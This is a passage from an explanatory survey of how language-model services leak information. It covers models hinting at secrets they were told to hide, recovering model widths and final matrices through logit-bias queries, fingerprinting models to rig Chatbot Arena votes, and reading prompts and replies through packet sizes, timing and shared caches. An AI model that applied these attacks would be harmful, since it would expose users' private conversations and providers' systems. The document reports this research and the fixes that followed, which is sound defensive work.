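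*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models, mostly small ones, in a version of the game that includes a discussion before the vote. Five of them gave the secret word itself as a clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but GPT-5-mini named it in the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game with the word "rugby", the GPT-5-mini players gave careful clues such as "scrum" and "ruck", and then one explained that all the clues pointed to rugby. When someone named the word, a caught chameleon guessed it 63% of the time, compared with 15% otherwise. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they listed the chameleon among the participants in the discussion but didn't warn the other players that it would read their messages.

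### Refusing and avoiding

Blocking every reply that contains a secret can itself leak information. In password-guarding games such as Gandalf, a player tries to get a language model to disclose a password. If a filter blocks only replies that contain the password, the player can infer from a blocked reply that the model was about to disclose it. Copilot's filter revealed what was in the training data through the same kind of response difference.

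A model can also leak a secret that it never states. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but many described things related to it. Given the word "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument and its bow. A second copy of each model then read two stories and had to choose the one written with a given word as the secret. For five of the seven models, the second copy chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

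Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid any theme connected with the word. The guesser did far worse than chance with most models, because their stories had moved conspicuously away from the word. For GPT-5.4 it was right 9% of the time, so anyone who knew about the instruction could reverse its choice and be right 91% of the time. With the milder instruction, reversing the choice is right 58% of the time. But the stronger instruction made the word harder to name from scratch. Across all seven models, a guesser with 20 tries found it in 2 of 210 stories, down from 45.

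When told to hide its word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew this pattern and received a story without a lighthouse could narrow the 15 possible words to four or five.

Holtzman and West's guesser did no better than chance with short jokes, but the jokes could still reveal that there was a secret. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and it always told a different joke, set in a library, when its instructions contained no secret word. Someone who knew this, as the guesser did not, could infer from the atoms joke that the instructions contained a secret word, though not which one.

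In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to keep a number secret and then gave them ordinary tasks, many of which involved writing other numbers. None of the models disclosed the number in 160 direct requests, but most avoided writing it anywhere else, and its absence revealed it. To infer the number, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each model on that model's habits.

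Suppose a model writes two-digit strings from 00 to 99 at random but never writes the secret one. After 1,000 strings, the chance that any other string is also missing is under half a percent, so a missing string is very likely the secret. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so a decoder has to learn what each model normally writes. With the best combination of task and decoder, Fairoze and colleagues recovered every two-digit secret in their test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini.

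More forceful instructions could make the leak worse. With a one-line instruction to Opus, the decoder got about 5% of digits right, below the 10% expected from guessing. With a long and emphatic policy, it got 64%. Gemini avoided the number almost completely, however the instruction was worded. The decoder could not recover other numbers in the conversation that nobody had told the model to protect.

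The attack works only if the attacker knows which model is running and how many digits the secret has, and if the instructions single out the secret. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, had no measurable leak with secrets of four or more digits. A game can prevent this kind of leak by having an ordinary program on a server hold the number or the Hangman word, check each guess and pass only the result to the model, which then has no secret to avoid.

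## Recovering or identifying the model behind a service

When a company sells access to a model, the model it wants to protect computes every answer, so a customer's queries may reveal its weights, its size or which model it is. A game, by contrast, can keep its hidden word away from the language model that talks to the player.

### Solving for the weights

Model extraction is the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour from its responses. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers could extract many of the models that cloud services offered at the time, often exactly.

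The easiest to extract is logistic regression, the two-class model that appeared earlier in the attacks on labels. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a confidence h between 0 and 1. Anyone can reverse the conversion:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = ln(h / (1 − h))

The customer chooses the inputs and can see h, so each query gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

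Suppose a lender's service takes two numbers, an applicant's income and debt, and returns its confidence that the applicant will repay a loan. A customer sends three queries.

| Income | Debt | Confidence | ln(h / (1 − h)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The constant is 0.5, the weight on income is 2 and the weight on debt is −1. The customer can now calculate the service's answer for any applicant without paying for it. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, for example, the sum is 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the confidence is 0.82.

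A query adds a new equation only if the customer could not have predicted its response from earlier ones. If the customer had sent (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the sums would have been 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. From the first two, the customer could work out that the weights add up to 1, and the third would only confirm it.

Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on public data and then extracted them using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Such an attack would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not on the amount of training data, so copying a model can cost little even if training it was expensive.

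They also extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on live services. Extracting a model of handwritten digits from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The equations for neural networks aren't linear, but a computer can still search for weights that fit the responses. Extracting a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

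Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, needed a different method because their confidence doesn't vary smoothly with the input. The confidence can still identify the branch where an input ends up. Tramèr and colleagues mapped the questions in the tree by changing one feature of the input at a time and watching for a new confidence. Mapping two trees on BigML, another prediction service, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

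Returning only the label didn't prevent extraction, but the attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries. For several types of model, the copies still matched the original on more than 99% of inputs.

### Counting independent responses

A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, with non-linear steps between them, and nobody can solve for all of them this way. Its last step is linear, however. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and the length of that list is the model's width. The model then multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

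logits = W × hidden vector

The matrix is the same for every request, and only the hidden vector changes. For example, a toy model with five tokens and a width of two could have a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). If the hidden vector is (a, b), the five logits are a, b, a + b, 2a + b and a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits of the five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4, −1 |
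| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The third list of logits is the second minus the first, entry by entry, so it is as predictable as the customer's wasted query to the lender. Every later list is also a combination of the first two, because two numbers determine all five logits. An outsider who keeps collecting lists will never find more than two independent ones, and can conclude that the model's width is two.

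The rank of the stacked responses is at most the width, and reaches it once the prompts have produced enough linearly independent hidden vectors. The method works only if the vocabulary is larger than the width, as it usually is. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's original LLaMA models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

Real services return log-probabilities instead of logits. The two differ by a constant within each list, and subtracting the list's average removes that constant while keeping the relations between lists. Rounding errors also prevent any list from being an exact combination of others. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of the stacked responses, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop.

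In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) checked the method on open models whose widths they knew. For one with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it came after 757 because the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

The commercial services of the time returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, such as the top five. But some let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit to make the token more or less likely, for example to block an unwanted word. A large enough bias could lift any token into the top five, where the customer could compare its log-probability with that of a reference token and subtract the bias. If a token with a bias of 10 appeared 7 points above the reference token, its original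 logit was 3 points below the reference token's. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary produced the complete list of logits relative to the reference token.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method on five of its models. They found that Ada had a width of 1,024 and Babbage 2,048, and they recovered the entire final matrix W of each, for about $4 and $12 respectively. OpenAI confirmed the sizes, and the recovered matrices were almost identical to the real ones after alignment. The alignment is necessary because different matrices can produce the same responses. For example, doubling every entry of W and halving every hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged.

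The final matrix is a small part of a language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because a single non-linear step breaks the argument.

Carlini and colleagues measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct but asked them not to publish the numbers. They did not extract the final matrix of either version, but estimated, by scaling up from the smaller models, that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

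Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time and did publish their estimate of the model's width. They collected nearly 6,000 responses from a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the width at 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only make the count too high. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models of that width did.

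Only the upper limit on the width, about 4,650, was measured. The custom of using powers of two is weak evidence for 4,096, because Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,536 for another OpenAI model, babbage-002, and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The estimate of 7 billion parameters depends on the guess about the width. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't support that guess either, because it concerned different versions of the model.

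Neither attack still works in its original form. According to a blog post by Carlini and colleagues, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, and warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's API had never accepted a logit bias, so the attack did not work there.

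### Later attacks with less information

Providers have since restricted their interfaces further. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial services now reveal no more than the log-probability of the token the model chose, and no longer accept a logit bias. Ellis and colleagues asked what an attacker could still learn under those conditions.

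Their method, NightVision, uses prompts made of unusual character sequences, after which the model might choose almost any token. It repeats each prompt many times and keeps the tokens that appear for nearly all the prompts. The log-probabilities of these shared tokens form a table much like the one above, and the attacker can again look for the point where new rows stop adding information.

Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four and within 10% for 12. Combining response times with the width also gave rough estimates of the number of layers and the total size.

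Cost is the main obstacle. A typical attack used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. The method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 logit-bias attack to reach the same accuracy. When the token budget was too small, as with Llama 3.1 8B, the method underestimated the model's width because it can't count directions that haven't yet appeared in the responses. Ellis and colleagues did not test the method on commercial services.

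In 2024, Carlini and colleagues suggested repairing the leak by replacing the logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not use. This repair was weaker than it looked, because a customer can block the model's first choice to see its second, then block that too, and eventually learn the order of the whole vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) showed that complete rankings alone are enough to recover the final matrix approximately. The proof assumes that hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution, which real ones do only roughly. The attack still worked fairly well with real text on Pythia 70M, a small open model, and improved with more rankings.

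Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables covering many prompts and many possible continuations, not just single tokens, also have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, including nonsensical ones. The result describes the whole model's behaviour, whereas the 2024 attacks concerned only its last layer.

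An outsider may be able to estimate a model's size roughly without seeing any probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that a model stores roughly 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a billion such facts would need about 4.5 billion parameters.

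To estimate the size of models, Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and calibrated the scores on 93 open models of known size. A model estimated at 300 billion parameters could plausibly have between 100 and 900 billion, and a model that refuses to answer many questions will look smaller than it is. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorised passages in a similar way to set minimum sizes for 21 closed models. It puts the main models from Google and Anthropic above 400 billion parameters.

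### The model behind Cursor's Composer 2

Sometimes a model's identity leaks without any calculation. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in AI, released a model called Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the company wanted its own model because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on their models, which limits its freedom to set prices. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, ahead of the 58.2 for Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 4.6.

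Users then noticed a model name in Cursor's API traffic referring to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed after users asked that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder instead reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

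The leak revealed that Cursor used Kimi K2.5, which customers hadn't been told at launch. Cursor had not stolen the model. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5.

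### Fingerprints in ordinary text

Fingerprinting means identifying which model produced a response from features of the response. A model's writing habits are enough to do this. A provider can remove the model's name from its traffic in minutes, but removing these habits is harder.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) studies the identification of anonymous models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Someone who could recognise a model before voting could always vote for or against it.

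In one study, researchers collected 50 replies per prompt from each of 22 models. For each prompt and each target model, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the target's replies from those of the other models. On English prompts, classifiers that used only how often each word appeared were 92% to 96% accurate, and those that used only the number of words in a reply were 67% to 78% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompts about mathematics or programming and prompts in other languages worked better than ordinary English ones, and the best prompts raised the accuracy above 95% for most models.

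Asking a model to identify itself also worked more than 90% of the time on the seven models tested. But the answer usually revealed only the model's family, such as Llama, and the Arena already discarded votes cast after a reply named a model.

The 95% figure comes from tests in which half the replies were the target's. In practice, false alarms would outnumber correct identifications, as they do with rare members in membership inference. In an arena with 100 equally common models, the ratio would be about five to one. This matters less for rigging a vote than for proving which model wrote a particular reply, since mistaken votes would be spread over many other models.

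In simulations based on past votes, an attacker needed about 700 votes to move a model from second place to first, and had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them because the model rarely came up. Moving another model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes and 206,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues informed the Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on protections such as logins and tests for automated visitors. The Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking this way.

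Fingerprinting can also distinguish among many models. Li cites LLMmap, a tool that identified with more than 95% accuracy which of 42 model versions was behind an API. This is harder than recognising one target, but it still requires the model to be on the list.

### Exact signatures

Log-probabilities can identify a model with far more certainty than writing style can. In the toy model with five tokens, the fifth logit always equals the first minus the second, so logits of 2, −1, 1, 3 and 5 can't have come from it. The outputs of a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096 satisfy nearly 96,000 such conditions, which another model's outputs would almost never satisfy by accident.

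Finlayson and colleagues (2024) tested this on versions of one open model saved at different points in its training. A response fitted the version that produced it and none of the neighbouring ones. They proposed that customers use this to watch for unannounced changes. If the logits change but still satisfy the old conditions, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the conditions change too, the provider has probably retrained all of it.

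Their 2026 work does the same with rankings. A model with seven tokens and a width of three can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings, and this share shrinks extremely fast as models grow. Each model can therefore produce only its own small set of rankings.

These signatures are too sensitive for some purposes. When Finlayson and colleagues gave Pythia 70M one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the new model could not produce any of the 100 complete rankings from the old model that they tested. A signature can confirm that a service runs an exact set of weights, but it would have been a poor way to connect Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, because Cursor had trained the latter much further.

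To show that one model was derived from another, an investigator needs traits that survive further training. Li suggests comparing wrong answers, because two unrelated models may both answer an obscure question correctly but are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. In Li's tests, the rate of shared mistakes helped to distinguish models with common weights from models that a company had retrained from scratch.

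### Checking for a substituted model

A customer who pays for one model may receive another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer digits and is cheaper to run. The provider might switch models deliberately or by mistake.

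In a 2025 audit summarised by Li, Gao and colleagues compared the responses of 31 services offering Llama models with those generated from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the services produced a different distribution of responses from the reference, and about ten samples per prompt were enough to detect the difference.

That result doesn't mean that 11 companies were cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may run the right model with a different temperature, a default system prompt or different software, usually without documenting it. These all change the responses. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference set-up will count these differences as substitution, so a fair test must allow for every reasonable way of running the advertised model.

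Substitutes can also be hard to detect. Li reports that when the substitute was a quantised version of the same model, statistical tests on the text alone were right only about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A provider could also switch models for only some requests. Suppose it sends 5% of them to a cheaper model, and an auditor can recognise that model every time. The probability that twenty test requests all reach the genuine model is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The auditor would need 59 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, and real tests are less reliable than this example assumes.

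Many proposed audits need access that customers don't have. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users of commercial services typically see a fixed interface and can't control the sampling or inspect internal logs. It proposes checking the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services provide. Other audits rely on data that a dishonest provider could falsify. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) compares services by the number of tokens they report for the same text, but acknowledges that a malicious intermediary could rewrite the counts.

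### Harm or accountability

Whether providers should close these leaks is a matter of dispute, and the answer depends partly on what leaks.

Providers have a financial reason to prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues observe that a provider may train a model cheaply or for free and recover the cost from fees for predictions. A customer who extracts the model after a few dozen queries can stop paying, or sell a competing copy. Extraction can also harm third parties. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it in private until one gets through. A copy may also expose the training data. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model of 40 people with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from their copy. Reconstructing the faces directly through the service would have taken about 800,000 queries.

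Companies have cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping the details of their language models secret. Carlini and colleagues add that a model's width gives a rough indication of its total size, and that each recovered detail makes the model less of a black box, which might help a later attack. On Chatbot Arena, hiding the models' identities protects the voters and every company in the ranking, so fingerprinting models there damages something of public value.

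Finlayson and colleagues argued the opposite in 2024, calling the leak a feature that providers might choose to keep. Customers whose products depend on a model have good reason to want to know when the provider changes it, as do developers who release a model for non-commercial use if a company is selling it, but neither group can look inside the service. Knowing the width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the final matrix or improve its own model, and outsiders could already imitate a model through distillation, which is training another model on its outputs.

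The case for secrecy is strong for a logistic regression sold by the query, because buyers can reconstruct the entire model from the responses. It is much weaker for what leaked from language models. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" from learning the final layer. They worried about what might follow, but the attacks published since have mostly recovered sizes and approximations at greater expense. Customers have a more immediate interest in knowing which model answered them. Cursor's customers learned about Kimi K2.5 through a leak, and the 11 services that deviated from Meta's weights did not tell their customers of any difference.

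The 2024 proposal had a serious flaw. The log-probabilities that let a customer check a model also let anyone recover its final matrix and use it to produce false log-probabilities that pass the check. Later signatures were designed to avoid this. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, used a second property of the responses. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last step, so their logits lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Checking whether a response lies on a known ellipse is easy, but finding the ellipse from responses takes a great many queries and a great deal of computing. They estimated that the queries alone would cost about $150,000 for a model like GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a larger one, and that fitting the ellipse for a typical model with 70 billion parameters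 would take thousands of years of computing.

A provider can also reveal a model's identity without revealing its weights by publishing rankings of the model's most likely tokens. For Pythia 70M, a ranking of the top 370 tokens was enough to rule out a closely related model about half the time. The rankings had to exceed about 16,000 tokens before the matrix recovered from them was closer to the real one than the related model's matrix was. A provider could choose a length between these two. Finlayson and colleagues also proved that finding weights to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof doesn't show that typical cases are hard, or that nobody could fake a single ranking.

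Finlayson and colleagues describe how the ellipse could settle a dispute. The law would require providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful response and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities against the ellipse. The user would need those log-probabilities, but by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still offered them, and only for a handful of models through workarounds.

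## Leaks through timing, length and usage counts

A provider can stop returning log-probabilities, but every reply still has a length and takes time to arrive. Both depend on the text, partly because providers use shortcuts to save computation. Some shortcuts, such as storing the model's weights with fewer digits, speed up all replies about equally. Others save the most work when the text is predictable or the service has recently processed the same text, so the speed of a reply carries information about its content.

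Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured this effect in successive versions of GPT-4. They timed the first 100 tokens of its replies to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to harder ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. Preview versions from the following winter were about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 was twice as fast.

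### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption adds only a fixed amount to the length of each message, so anyone watching the network, such as an internet provider, could work out how many characters each token had.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used these lengths in *What Was Your Prompt?* to reconstruct replies from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Each message contained the whole reply so far, so the increase in size from one message to the next was the length of the newest token. Most tokens include the space before the word, so the sentence "I need more details about your rash." produces the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1.

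Many sentences have the same sequence of token lengths. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so a sentence missing one of each has nearly 800,000 possible completions. To choose among them, Weiss and colleagues trained two language models on replies from GPT-4. The first turned the lengths of a reply's opening sentence into text. The second did the same for each later sentence, but also received the reconstructed sentence before it. The researchers found where sentences ended by looking for tokens of length 1, which are nearly always punctuation because even the word "a" comes with a space.

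They tested the method on 10,000 replies and counted a reconstruction as successful if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original's. By this standard, they recovered the topic of 53% of opening sentences. For 27% the similarity was above 0.9, and about 13% were exactly right. The success rate for whole replies was 38%. Opening sentences are easier to reconstruct than the rest because assistants tend to begin with stock phrases.

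The threshold of 0.5 came from a survey in which 100 people judged whether reconstructions revealed the topic, but it is lenient. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it changed a sentence about foods that help with mental focus into one about foods that help with weight loss. The success rate for opening sentences fell from 53% to 28% on topics unlike those in the training data.

The attack also worked on real network traffic, succeeding on 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT's website and 41% from Copilot when the services sent tokens one at a time. It succeeded on 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Weiss and colleagues warned the companies in February 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Cloudflare, which runs AI services, added a random amount of padding to each message.

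### Recognising the topic of a conversation

An eavesdropper needs much less information to detect that someone is asking about a particular subject than to reconstruct the reply. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They tested 28 models from various providers.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, sent each one 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 versions out of the training data to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings. The score summarises what share of flagged conversations are about money laundering as the classifier is set to catch more of the conversations on that topic. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test.

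The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes usually revealed much more than timing. For Mistral Large, for example, a classifier that used only sizes scored 100%, while the best one that used only timing scored 64%. Sending several tokens at once reduced the leak for some models but not others. Classifiers scored 83.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens per message, but 99% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about four.

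McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They acknowledge that these figures are projections, and the test was too small to establish them. Even if a classifier flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1 in 3,900. Among 10,000 conversations, that rate would produce two or three false alarms for at most one correct identification. However, an eavesdropper could strengthen the attack by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations.

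They notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI added the random text mentioned earlier to its streamed messages, and Microsoft copied this fix for the models on its Azure cloud service. Mistral added a field with a similar effect.

The results for the 28 models predate these fixes. In a separate test of GPT-4o mini on Azure, adding random text reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, because the text hides each token's length but not the timing or the total amount of data. Yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical.

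The two findings are compatible, because a high score on a balanced test can be useless when the topic is rare. GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% in the main test even without the random text. If one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of those conversations would have been right about only 2.3% of the ones flagged. The fix therefore probably protects against mass surveillance with the classifiers of 2025, but it protects someone already under suspicion less well, since the topic is then no longer rare.

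### Several tokens at a time

Speculative decoding makes the timing and size of messages depend on how predictable the text is. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one step, which takes far less time than generating them one by one. If the draft has five tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those three and replaces the fourth with its own. The service therefore sends several tokens at once when the text is predictable and one at a time when it is surprising.

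Carlini and Nasr showed that someone watching the network could use this pattern. On ChatGPT's website, they used timing and packet sizes to distinguish medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after a single reply. They also identified a conversation's language, out of ten, about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a related test, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timing worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

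Timing over a network is noisy, but the number of tokens in a burst also affects packet size. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) compared timing and packet size as signals, using a server more than 1,500 miles away that ran Llama 3 8B on vLLM, a widely used open program for serving language models. The eavesdropper had to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows the accuracy at different temperature settings.

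| Temperature | Packet sizes | Timing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% |

For this reason, the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) classifies the leak as one through packet sizes and boundaries, to which timing may contribute. Padding every token to the same length doesn't stop the leak, because a packet with five padded tokens is still larger than a packet with one. Wei and colleagues could still identify more than half of the questions after such padding.

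These accuracies assume that the eavesdropper knows the exact list of questions. When Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on one wording and tested it on another, using three other kinds of speculative decoding, the best accuracy ranged from about 19% to 40%. This is still far above 2%, so the pattern reveals something about the subject as well as the exact text.

An ordinary user can also exploit speculative decoding to learn the operator's secrets. In one version, called REST, the drafts come from a store of existing text, which might include private documents or other customers' conversations. If several tokens arrive together, that sequence must be in the store. Wei and colleagues asked a model to continue phrases they had already found this way, and in three hours they extracted about 200,000 sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations. An operator can prevent this by using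 only public text for the drafts.

Sparse attention is another shortcut that leaks information, in this case to someone who runs a program on the same graphics processor. The model reads only the earlier tokens that seem relevant to the current one, so the parts of memory it uses depend on the text. In *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) inferred attributes of users' questions, such as an illness, with 90.9% average success and reconstructed replies with 87.3%. The attacker must run a program on the victim's processor and know the system prompt, so the attack threatens shared hardware more than a commercial API whose customers can only send requests.

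### Prompts that another customer has sent

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. For each token, it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions or document, so services often store these numbers and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way. The model then has less to process, so the reply starts sooner.

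If customers share this cache, one can find out what another has sent. Suppose a clinic submits a long standard form with a patient's diagnosis near the end. Another customer who knows the form can fill in a guess, submit it and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. The two prompts must match from the beginning, because the numbers for each token depend on everything before it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for such sharing in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another and measured how long the first token took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for new prompts, which could not have been in the cache.

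Response times vary for many reasons, so Gu and colleagues used the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible time, the test compares the share of suspected cache hits that had arrived by then with the share of responses to new prompts that had. If 80% of the suspected hits but only 10% of the responses to new prompts had arrived within 0.4 seconds, the gap would be 0.7. The test takes the largest such gap and computes the probability of a gap at least that large if the service had no cache. Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in 100 million. With 250 times of each kind, a gap of roughly 0.3 would meet that threshold.

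Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. The researchers reported the results to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

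The timing test found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, but DeepSeek's replies listed how many tokens had come from a cache, which proved that caching was taking place. The counts also confirmed that each user had a separate cache. An operator who shares a cache between users and hides the timing difference would therefore also have to hide these counts and any discount for cached tokens on the bill.

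Caching also revealed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small processes each token without looking at later ones, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Some embedding models work this way and others read the whole text in both directions, but only the first kind can reuse the cached beginning of a prompt. A customer could detect this reuse with only their own prompts, so giving everyone a separate cache would not have concealed the model's design.

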